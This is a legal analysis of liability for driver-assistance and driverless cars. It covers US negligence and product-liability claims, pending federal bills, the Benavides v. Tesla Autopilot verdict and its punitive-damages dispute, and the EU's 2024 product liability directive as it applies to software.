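The saving depends on what the victim must prove the company did carelessly. Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms* predicts that lawyers will switch from ordinary negligence to product liability, including claims of negligence in planning or designing the product. A victim who alleges careless design still needs experts to examine the engineering. It is cheaper to claim that the car drove carelessly, regardless of how it was designed.

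American courts might allow that claim without a new statute. In 2018 motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors after a collision with one of its self-driving test cars in San Francisco. Nilsson alleged that the car itself had driven negligently, and GM conceded in its written answer that the car had to use reasonable care. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the theory.

### Updates after a crash

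Suppose that two weeks after hitting the man with the plywood, the company sends every car an update that recognizes people carrying large objects. The man's lawyer will want to tell the jury about the update. Federal rules of evidence don't allow a later repair as proof of negligence or a defect, since companies might otherwise put off repairs. They do allow it as proof that a fix was feasible, if the company disputes that. In a federal court, the company may therefore prefer to concede that the fix was possible and argue that it had no earlier reason to make it. California's state courts are less restrictive and accept such evidence in strict-liability claims.

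If the company's engineers had recorded a dozen near misses with people carrying furniture, the two-week repair suggests they could have prevented the crash. Gober says companies often know more about a product's dangers than the government did when the product went on sale.

A recall can provide similar evidence. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles in Texas* (2026) reports that a Waymo drove into floodwater in April and that Waymo then recalled about 3,500 vehicles. A passenger whose robotaxi entered a flooded road after the recall would have a stronger negligence claim than a passenger in the April incident, because Waymo could no longer say it didn't know about the danger.

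It is less clear whether a company must keep improving software that was reasonable when it was new. Courts traditionally judge a design by what was feasible at the time of sale. Under the Restatement, a seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers later. It has no general duty to recall the product, but it can be liable if it fails to carry out a recall that a regulator orders, or if it carries out a voluntary recall carelessly.

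That rule made sense when a repair meant tracking down thousands of products already sold. A software company can update its whole fleet overnight at almost no cost per car. If it also operates the cars, it decides each day whether to send them out. A court could reasonably find the company negligent if it kept sending them out with a fault it knew was dangerous. Each update might also count as a new design with its own date, so the company could not rely on what was feasible when the car left the factory. No settled rule yet covers either point.

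### The defence that federal rules displace state claims

A manufacturer may argue preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. But under the federal vehicle-safety statute, meeting a federal standard does not by itself exempt anyone from liability under state common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims.

The Supreme Court has blocked some product-liability claims that conflict with federal safety rules. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. She lost because the federal rule had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the federal rule also let manufacturers choose, between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for one rear seat, but the Court allowed the claim because preserving that choice was not an important aim of the rule.

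No federal standard yet prescribes how driving software must behave, so driverless-car makers have little to rely on. That may change, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

The purpose of those requirements would matter as much as their content. Suppose NHTSA required a safe stop after a failure but let manufacturers choose between the lane and the shoulder to encourage different designs. A manufacturer could then use *Geier* against a motorcyclist who argued that the car should have reached the shoulder. If NHTSA only set a minimum that manufacturers could exceed, the motorcyclist's claim should survive. Gober expects manufacturers to raise the defence either way.

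Federalism is another reason to treat driving software as a "computer driver". The federal government regulates vehicle equipment, while states regulate drivers, so control over liability could shift to the federal government when equipment replaces the driver. Widen and Koopman (2023) argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* that treating the software as a driver would leave that control with the states.

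### The SELF DRIVE Act and other bills

The main proposal in Congress is the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced in the House on 5 February 2026. The bill would require a manufacturer to have a safety case before selling an automated driving system, and NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to write a standard containing this requirement. A driverless passenger car would have to let people inside order a safe stop and get out, but federal safety standards could not require it to have a steering wheel.

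Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes the bill as preempting state laws on automated vehicles, but the text introduced in February is narrower. It would stop states from banning the sale of a system that has a safety case and from requiring their own reports on the crashes it covers. Complying with the safety-case requirement would not exempt anyone from common-law liability, so the man with the plywood could still sue. Greenberg Traurig likewise concludes that the bill would not shield manufacturers that comply. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objects to the bill for other reasons. In testimony to Congress, Brooks (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about its "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority".

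The bill could still affect lawsuits through the evidence it creates. A safety case would have to describe the system's backup parts, its hazard analysis and the standard the manufacturer used to judge its performance. If the analysis listed people carrying large objects as a hazard and the company launched the cars without testing for it, the victim's lawyers could demand that document and show it to the jury. A thorough analysis with good test results would help the company.

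A January discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives contained two provisions that did not appear in the bill as introduced. One, a bracketed clause, would have made the driving system the legal driver while it was switched on. The other would have let manufacturers include in the safety case their procedures for checking software updates and reversing bad ones. Keeping the second provision and making it compulsory would have given courts a clearer basis for judging a company's conduct after launch.

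A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, although she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the full committee had not reached agreement in mid-June. The committee's leaders hoped to add the bill to a larger package on roads and transport. The bill will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

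Democratic Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the Stay in Your Lane Act, which Greenberg Traurig describes as putting safety and operating limits ahead of rapid deployment. If federal law confined cars to declared limits, a victim could use a breach of those limits as evidence of negligence. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the highway bill to include a national framework, according to Transport Topics' *Cruz Advocates for National Autonomous Framework*. Peters and colleagues report that the committee was working on its own legislation in June.

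A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers driverless trucks. Only a House committee had passed it, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. The safety case for a driverless truck would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. This would put a comparison with human drivers into federal law, but for approving trucks, not for deciding injury claims. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* describes the effect on state rules as narrow, because the bill mainly adjusts a power the Transportation Department already has.

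### Why so few claims have reached judgment

As of 2026, there appears to be no American verdict on whether a driverless car's software was defective. The law firm Greenberg Traurig mentions rulings that imposed strict liability but does not name a case. The $243 million verdict against Tesla in *Benavides* in August 2025 concerned a driver-assistance system.

FreightWaves notes that many disputes end in private settlements, often with confidentiality agreements. A settlement compensates the victim but leaves later victims no ruling to rely on. To use the app, passengers can also be required to accept arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Smith told a Senate committee that this process often favours developers heavily and takes place in secret, according to Land Line, a magazine for truckers. A pedestrian or cyclist has usually accepted no such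 terms, so the first judgment on driverless software may well come in a case brought by someone outside the car.

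## How blame is divided and proved in court: the Tesla cases

In 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver-assistance case that led to the $243 million verdict. The case is now on appeal.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping it would help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019 he was driving in the dark on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road a few miles from his home. He had switched on Autopilot, a level 2 system that controls the car's speed and keeps it in its lane. On such roads Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph.

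He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

Most of the facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither warned McGee nor braked. McGee accepted that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away if he had been looking. At 62 mph, he would have had about 11 seconds before reaching it, and hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped the car in about 55 metres.

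### Two accounts of the cause

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo claimed that Tesla had given inadequate warnings and that Autopilot's design had three defects:

- Drivers could use it on roads for which Tesla had not designed it.
- It checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel instead of with a camera.
- Its automatic braking did not respond to hazards outside the car's lane.

The claim about roads had good support in Tesla's own owner's manual, which described the steering function as only for highways and limited-access roads. The car evidently identified Card Sound Road as neither, because it applied the 45 mph limit there, so Tesla could presumably have blocked automatic steering there too.

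McGee's record supported the claim about attention. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the night of the crash he had received one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that he had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was doing that. Tesla also pointed to its warnings, including those in the manual, which McGee had never read. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely, but that he had also expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

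The plaintiffs had a harder time proving that the alleged defects caused the crash. Their experts accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. He might also have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. One expert, the robotics professor Mary Cummings, thought he had trusted the car to make up for his inattention, but she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. The 23 strikeouts were at least some evidence that he had come to rely on the system.

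Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. But Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had neither agreed to use Autopilot nor ignored its warnings.

### Dividing the compensation

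In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Dividing blame by percentage like this is called apportionment. In Florida, each party at fault generally pays only its own share of the compensation. The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the jury's totals for the parents and Angulo, and the other figures are calculated from the percentages.

| Victim | Total losses | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
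|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| **Total** | **$129 million** | **$42.57 million** | **$86.43 million** |

Each percentage point of fault therefore cost Tesla $1.29 million. McGee had reached his own settlement with the family, and Tesla does not have to make up whatever he could not pay. Some other states apply joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from one party and leaves that party to seek the other parties' shares from them.

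The percentages matter even more when the injured person is the driver. Under a law Florida passed in 2023, people who are more than half to blame for their own injuries generally recover nothing. Today, a driver found 67 per cent at fault could not recover damages from Tesla, even if the jury also found the car defective.

### The $200 million punishment

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. McGee's fault did not reduce this sum. Florida allows punitive damages only on "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a much higher standard than strict liability.

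Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

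#### Three times what?

On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. If the court left Tesla liable, they asked it to remove the punitive damages or reduce them to "three times the net compensatory damages", according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Florida law normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation "awarded to each claimant". More than $72 million depends on the word "net" in the states' request, because the cap reduces the punitive award only if the court multiplies Tesla's share of the victims' losses rather than the total.

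| Base for the cap | Compensation used | Maximum punitive damages | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net (Tesla's share) | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Gross (all losses) | $129 million | $387 million | $242.57 million |

On the net basis, the $200 million award would fit under the cap only if Tesla had been at least 52 per cent at fault.

Tesla argues that a court "awards" victims only what the judgment orders the defendant to pay. In its example, a defendant who is 1 per cent responsible for $300,000 in losses would owe $3,000 in compensation, but could face $900,000 in punitive damages if the cap were based on the total losses (a gross base). However, basing the cap on the defendant's share (a net base) lowers the maximum punishment for the same misconduct whenever somebody else was also careless.

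In *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), Florida's Supreme Court compared punitive damages with compensation after the reduction for shared fault. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla, says this "effectively forecloses" the gross base (compensation before that reduction). Tesla is more cautious in its own motion and concedes that the court did not expressly interpret the cap. The net base fits the cap's wording better, but the court has yet to settle the point.

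The parties also disagree about a pretrial deal. Tesla says the deal limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, while the plaintiffs say the multiple applied to all the compensation, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million*.

#### Whether any punishment is allowed

Tesla argues more broadly that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (published in Hall Approved's *Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2025*, 2025), a February 2025 ruling about another fatal Autopilot crash. The court held that the victim's estate could not add a claim for punitive damages because the estate had not shown the required level of negligence. The court noted that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards.

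Judge Bloom distinguished *Banner* because the plaintiffs in her case had evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. In June 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Perlmutter v. Federal Insurance Co*, Florida's Supreme Court held that judges may not weigh the evidence when deciding whether to let a plaintiff add such a claim. If the *Banner* court did weigh the evidence, its ruling may now carry less authority, which could help the plaintiffs in Judge Bloom's case.

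Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to the amount it owes in compensation, which would reduce its total to $85.14 million. Without punitive damages, it would owe $42.57 million, less than the settlement it turned down.

Business groups want the appeals court to reject liability altogether. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* that Tesla might have reduced its legal risk by offering no driver assistance, and that this incentive would discourage useful safety features. It also argues that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could cause false stops and rear-end crashes. These objections to the braking claim are serious, but they are weaker against the claim about roads, which would have required Tesla only to enforce a limit in its own manual.

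### What the car recorded

Most of the evidence about the final seconds came from the car. Different records covered different facts, some of which were still disputed before the trial.

| Question | Useful record | Evidence in *Benavides* |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the speed? | Accelerator position | McGee had pressed the pedal and reached 62 mph |
| Could the car still brake by itself? | Status of each Autopilot and braking function | The parties disagreed |
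| What did the car detect? | Camera images and the software's detections | Stop sign, road edge, pedestrian and Tahoe |
| Had the car warned the driver? | Log of alerts | Five audible warnings earlier in the drive, but none about the obstacles |

The manufacturer designs these records and usually has the best tools for reading them. In an American lawsuit, the victim can demand them through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and new European rules also let courts order disclosure. But a victim's lawyers can't tell that a file is missing unless they know it exists.

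On a Bloomberg podcast, Cummings accused Tesla of a cover-up. She said that the company had tried not to hand over the data and that a forensic specialist had recovered deleted files. According to Cummings, the files showed that the software detected the end of the road several seconds ahead and still planned a path into the wilderness beyond it. Tesla attached a transcript of the podcast to its motion.

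Tesla denies any cover-up. It says in its motion that before the trial Judge Bloom had found no bad faith, and that the plaintiffs' experts had received the relevant data. Electrek later reported that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. If that report is right, she took a harsher view after the trial than before it.

The dispute also affects the appeal. Judge Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, since nothing the company did after the crash could have caused the injuries. However, she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla knew about the defects. Cummings then said she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up, and Tesla cites her remark in seeking a new trial. Her opinion is weak evidence of the jurors' reasoning, but there is a real risk that they confused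 the two issues.

#### A recorder of who was driving

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which records speed, braking and accelerator use for a few seconds around a crash. A recorder for automated driving adds a history of whether the driver or the system was in control. UN Regulation 157 requires one in the level 3 cars it covers. The recorder must log handovers and takeover requests, which German law also requires cars to record, as well as each minimal risk manoeuvre and each time the driver overrides the system.

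If the log shows that a level 3 system switched on at 21:05 and the car hit someone at 21:14, with no takeover request or override in between, then the system was driving, and the owner can prove it without a machine learning expert. If the log instead shows that the driver took the wheel four seconds before the crash, a court still has to decide whether the system had already made the crash unavoidable.

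At level 2, the same recorder is less useful for deciding who is to blame, because the driver is responsible even while Autopilot is on. A single on/off entry would also have been too crude for *Benavides*, because McGee controlled the speed while some of Autopilot's functions stayed active. The recorder has to log steering, cruise control and emergency braking separately, and store the entries where the manufacturer cannot alter them without being detected.

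### The house in Texas

In 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding points towards the driver being to blame, even though the car had a driver-assistance system.

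McGee had also overridden part of Autopilot, so an override does not automatically clear the manufacturer. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* linked his behaviour to the design by arguing that months of using Autopilot had made him complacent. Someone suing Tesla over the Texas crash would need similar evidence of why the driver pressed the pedal, or proof that a reasonable design would have refused the command. A car that ignores a floored accelerator could be dangerous too, for example when its driver is trying to clear a railway crossing.

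Federal law bars the use of the board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in damages trials, so lawyers in such a lawsuit could not rely on the investigators' finding and would have to prove the override using the car's data and their own experts.

### The settlements of 2026

Two other cases might have answered questions that *Benavides* left open, but Tesla settled both on undisclosed terms.

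The first concerned Johna Story, a 71-year-old who got out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. A Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit and killed her. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported the settlement on 1 July. A trial could have tested whether a system that relies on cameras is defective if it cannot cope with glare. NHTSA is still investigating that problem, and says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect poor camera visibility until immediately before impact.

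In September Tesla settled a claim over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck on a California freeway in 2023. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. His family said Tesla's advertising had led him to believe the car would drive itself. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge had called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and cleared the case for trial.

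That trial would have tested Tesla's marketing better than *Benavides* did. In *Benavides*, there was no evidence that McGee had heard any of the claims that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had made about the car, and Judge Bloom did not let the jury use those claims to justify punitive damages. A California jury would have had to decide whether a driver who believed such claims could hold Tesla responsible despite the warnings in the car.

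### What applies to a car with no driver

All of these cases concern driver assistance, and much of the argument does not apply when nobody is at the wheel. A robotaxi company cannot blame a passenger for looking at a phone. The design of attention warnings and the meaning of the name "Autopilot" become irrelevant. A driverless system is also supposed to stop at stop signs, so Tesla's argument that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash would be far less persuasive.

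Cummings said in the podcast that once cars drive themselves, "there's no scapegoat. It's all them." She is right that there would be no driver to blame, but McGee's 67 per cent share of the blame would not automatically pass to the developer. The victim would still need to prove a defect or negligence, and a jury could assign shares to the operator, the carmaker, a repair firm or another motorist. The companies may also blame one another, as Tesla blamed McGee.

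The disputes over evidence carry over almost unchanged to robotaxi cases. A robotaxi company holds the camera recordings, the software's detections and the messages between the car and its remote assistants, so a victim depends on the company for evidence even more than the plaintiffs in *Benavides* depended on Tesla. Judge Bloom let the jury hear about other Autopilot crashes to show that Tesla knew of them, and a victim could use a robotaxi fleet's record in the same way. The argument that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads is stronger still against a developer whose car leaves its operating limits with nobody on board to take over.

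The Eleventh Circuit's ruling on punitive damages could also influence claims against driverless-car companies in Florida. But if a jury blamed one company for all of a $129 million loss, the net and gross figures would be the same. The cap would be $387 million on either reading, which would allow a $200 million punitive award.

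## How the European Union's new law treats software

Under the European Union's new law on defective products, a manufacturer whose defective car injures a bystander owes full compensation, even if a careless driver contributed to the crash. Florida generally divides compensation by fault, so in *Benavides* Tesla owed the bystanders only a third of their losses. Under the European rule, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million assessed by the Florida jury instead of $42.57 million, and could then have tried to recover the driver's share from McGee. European courts would probably have valued the losses lower.

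The new law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). A directive sets rules that each member state must write into its own law. This one covers products that reach the EU market or enter service there after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither the new directive nor the old one from 1985. The EU corrected the date in May. Cars already on the market stay under the old directive, so courts will apply both for years.

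| Issue | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Not mentioned, so its status was disputed | A product |
| Defects that arise after sale | Usually no liability | Liability if they come from software the manufacturer controls |
| Property damage | Only above €500 | Any amount |
| Limit on total liability | Countries could set one | None allowed |
| Evidence held by the manufacturer | No EU rule | Courts can order disclosure |
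| Proof | Victim proves the defect and the cause | The same, but courts must sometimes presume them |

### Who is liable for the software

Software is a product under the directive whether it is stored in the car, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription. American courts still disagree about whether it is one. A developer that supplies a driving system to a carmaker also counts as a manufacturer, and if the system makes the car defective, the victim can claim the whole loss from either company. The developer can escape liability by proving that the carmaker's design or instructions caused the defect. A carmaker may agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from a small software firm, but the agreement cannot reduce what the victim receives.

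The directive also covers robotaxi companies that sell rides rather than cars. It defines manufacturers to include companies that make a product for their own use, and liability can begin when the product enters commercial service. A company that substantially modifies someone else's car, for example by adding a driving system, becomes the manufacturer of the modified car. If the original carmaker agreed to the conversion, it may also remain liable. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer, which could help people injured by Chinese robotaxis in Europe.

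A digital service counts as a component of the car if the manufacturer controls it and the car needs it for one of its functions, as a navigation system needs traffic data. The software behind remote assistance would probably qualify. A remote assistant's wrong answer is a harder case, because the directive does not cover services as such.

The European Union's directive excludes mobile networks but, according to its preamble, a product that relies on an internet connection can be defective if it becomes unsafe without one. Robotaxis that stop in a fast lane when they lose their connection, as Baidu's may have done in Wuhan, would be an obvious example.

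### When software is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The victim does not have to propose a better design, as many American victims must. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including:

- the product's design, presentation and instructions
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- its ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale
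- the effect of other products that people are likely to use with it
- when it left the manufacturer's control
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
- recalls and other safety measures
- the needs of its intended users
- for a product meant to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so

Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the preamble mentions a machine operator who loses concentration. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to argue that a driver like McGee looking away was unforeseeable. Warnings alone cannot make an unsafe product safe. The factor about learning concerns software that changes in use. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

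A later update that improves the software does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. However, the preamble allows a court to find a product defective without examining it, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts treat a software version as a production series, a judgment that one car was defective could help everyone else injured by cars running that version.

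### Updates and defences

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence under the new directive if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The manufacturer has control for as long as it can send updates, so a carmaker that can update its cars remotely may have control for most of the cars' working lives.

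The directive makes the manufacturer liable for the harm if a missing update leaves the car unsafe, although it creates no duty to supply updates. A manufacturer that has sent the update is not liable merely because the owner failed to install it, and an owner injured as a result may receive less compensation or none. A pedestrian could still argue that the car should have refused to drive itself without the update, as California requires of private cars.

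If a hacker forges a stop order by exploiting a weakness that made the car less safe than the public could expect, the manufacturer still owes the victims full compensation.

The most disputed defence covers development risks, which are defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. The relevant period includes the time the product was under the manufacturer's control, so a carmaker that still updates a 2027 model in 2031 will probably have to keep up with research published in between.

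This defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. Testing can reveal a mistake that nobody can explain, so developers of machine-learning systems may not be able to use the defence just because no engineer can predict every mistake such a system will make. Member states may exclude the defence. Finland does so, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws.

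A manufacturer can also escape liability if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect. Official approval of the car is not enough.

### Damage and time limits

Only natural persons can claim. They can recover losses from death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, such as trauma after being trapped in a robotaxi on an expressway. They can also claim for damaged property, unless they used it only for work, and for lost or corrupted data that they did not use for work. National law determines whether they receive anything for pain and suffering.

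The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself. If a driving system that came with the car steers it into a wall, the owner can use the directive to claim for a broken leg and a ruined laptop, but not for the car.

Victims have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims also expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A pedestrian hit in 2039 by a car first sold in January 2027 would therefore be too late to sue, even if the manufacturer had updated the car a week earlier.

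A software update restarts the ten-year liability period if it counts as a substantial modification. Where safety rules set no threshold, an update is substantial if it changes the car's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. A manufacturer that lists many future features in that assessment may therefore avoid restarting the period. A substantial update might also bring a car sold before December 2026 under the new rules, but courts have not yet decided this.

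### How a victim gets the evidence and proves the claim

The victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in stages:

1. The victim presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can demand that they be easy to understand.
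3. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A car without a legally required data recorder breaks such a rule.
4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
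5. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, particularly for technical reasons, the victim only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume them.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

#### A crash after an overnight update

Suppose a car first sold in 2027 installs a software update and, five hours later, hits a pedestrian at a crossing while driving itself. A shop's camera shows that the car did not slow down, and the owner says it had always stopped there before. This evidence should be enough to make the pedestrian's claim for compensation plausible. The pedestrian asks for the car's logs, the test results for the update and reports of similar incidents, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose them.

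If the manufacturer withholds the logs, the court presumes that the car was defective. It must then decide whether the defect caused the crash, which is hard when nobody outside the company knows what the defect was. If the court presumes that the updated software failed to recognize pedestrians, it can also presume that the defect caused a collision with a pedestrian, because such a collision is typical of that defect.

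The manufacturer might argue that the pedestrian cannot use the rule for excessively difficult cases, because it applies "despite the disclosure of evidence" and there has been no disclosure. A court would probably reject this argument, since accepting it would reward the company for withholding the logs. To rebut the presumptions, the manufacturer would have to show that something else caused the crash, such as a brake failure after a botched repair, and the best evidence of that may be in the logs it withheld.

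**The manufacturer hands everything over.** Now the pedestrian has millions of lines of data and a machine-learning system whose decisions even experts struggle to explain. Suppose the incident reports show that near misses with pedestrians rose from 2 to 6 per million kilometres after the update. If nothing else changed and this crash resembled the near misses, the chance that the update caused it is:

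(6 − 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 67 per cent

German civil courts normally require certainty that leaves no reasonable doubt, so 67 per cent would fall short. The directive gives no percentage for "likely", but 67 per cent should be enough. The pedestrian does not have to explain how the software works or prove that explaining it would be difficult.

If near misses had risen only from 2 to 3, the chance that the update caused the pedestrian's injury would be 33 per cent, and the pedestrian would probably lose without other evidence. Everyone else hit after the update would probably lose too, even though the update had caused a third of their injuries.

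The pedestrian may not need any of this data. If a car drives over a crossing in daylight without braking, that may be an obvious malfunction, like the exploding glass bottle in the directive's preamble. The case for an obvious malfunction is weaker if the pedestrian ran out from behind a van.

### Which countries are ready

Member states must have their new laws in place by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had prepared drafts, and seven had taken first steps. It found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

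Germany's parliament passed the new act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The act is the country's first comprehensive overhaul of product liability since 1989, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

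If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, an injured person there would have to sue under the old law, because a directive does not normally bind companies directly. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The victim might also be able to claim compensation from the state for missing the deadline.

Countries generally may not make their rules stricter or weaker than the directive, but Reed Smith notes that proposals in Finland and Sweden already use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". The pedestrian might find it easier to qualify for the final presumption in Stockholm than in Munich, unless the EU's Court of Justice rules that the wording departs too far from the directive.

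### Owners, insurers and the withdrawn AI law

The directive leaves in place claims that do not depend on a defect, such as those under Germany's strict liability for car owners. A German victim therefore needs a product claim against the manufacturer mainly when losses exceed the limit on the owner's liability. If an automated car causes €14 million in injury losses in one accident, the owner's strict liability stops at €10 million, and the victims can seek the other €4 million from the manufacturer. A product claim can also help the person in the driver's seat, whom the owner's strict liability generally does not protect.

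Insurers may use the directive more often than pedestrians do. An insurer that pays a victim and legally takes over the claim can bring it against the manufacturer, apparently with the same right to disclosure. This should make it cheaper to recover the money, since the insurer can ask for evidence that it previously had to reconstruct. But a court may doubt that a large insurer with its own engineers faces "excessive difficulties".

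The European Commission had planned a second law for claims based on carelessness. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had considered the directive unnecessary alongside the new product-liability rules, while Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of it, opposed the withdrawal.

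The gap matters when the operator did not make the car. If a taxi firm keeps sending out a robotaxi with a damaged sensor, the victim's negligence claim falls under national law, and the new European disclosure rules do not apply to it. Victims are worst off in countries where owners are not strictly liable.

### Objections from industry and consumers

Germany's main industry federation, the BDI, argues that the reform shifts a balanced system against manufacturers and invites abusive claims. In its entry in the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages (2026), the BDI calls for courts to interpret the new rules narrowly. The German chambers of commerce expect people to become more willing to sue, according to DIHK's *Product liability extended*, and the legal blog Inside Privacy also predicts more claims.

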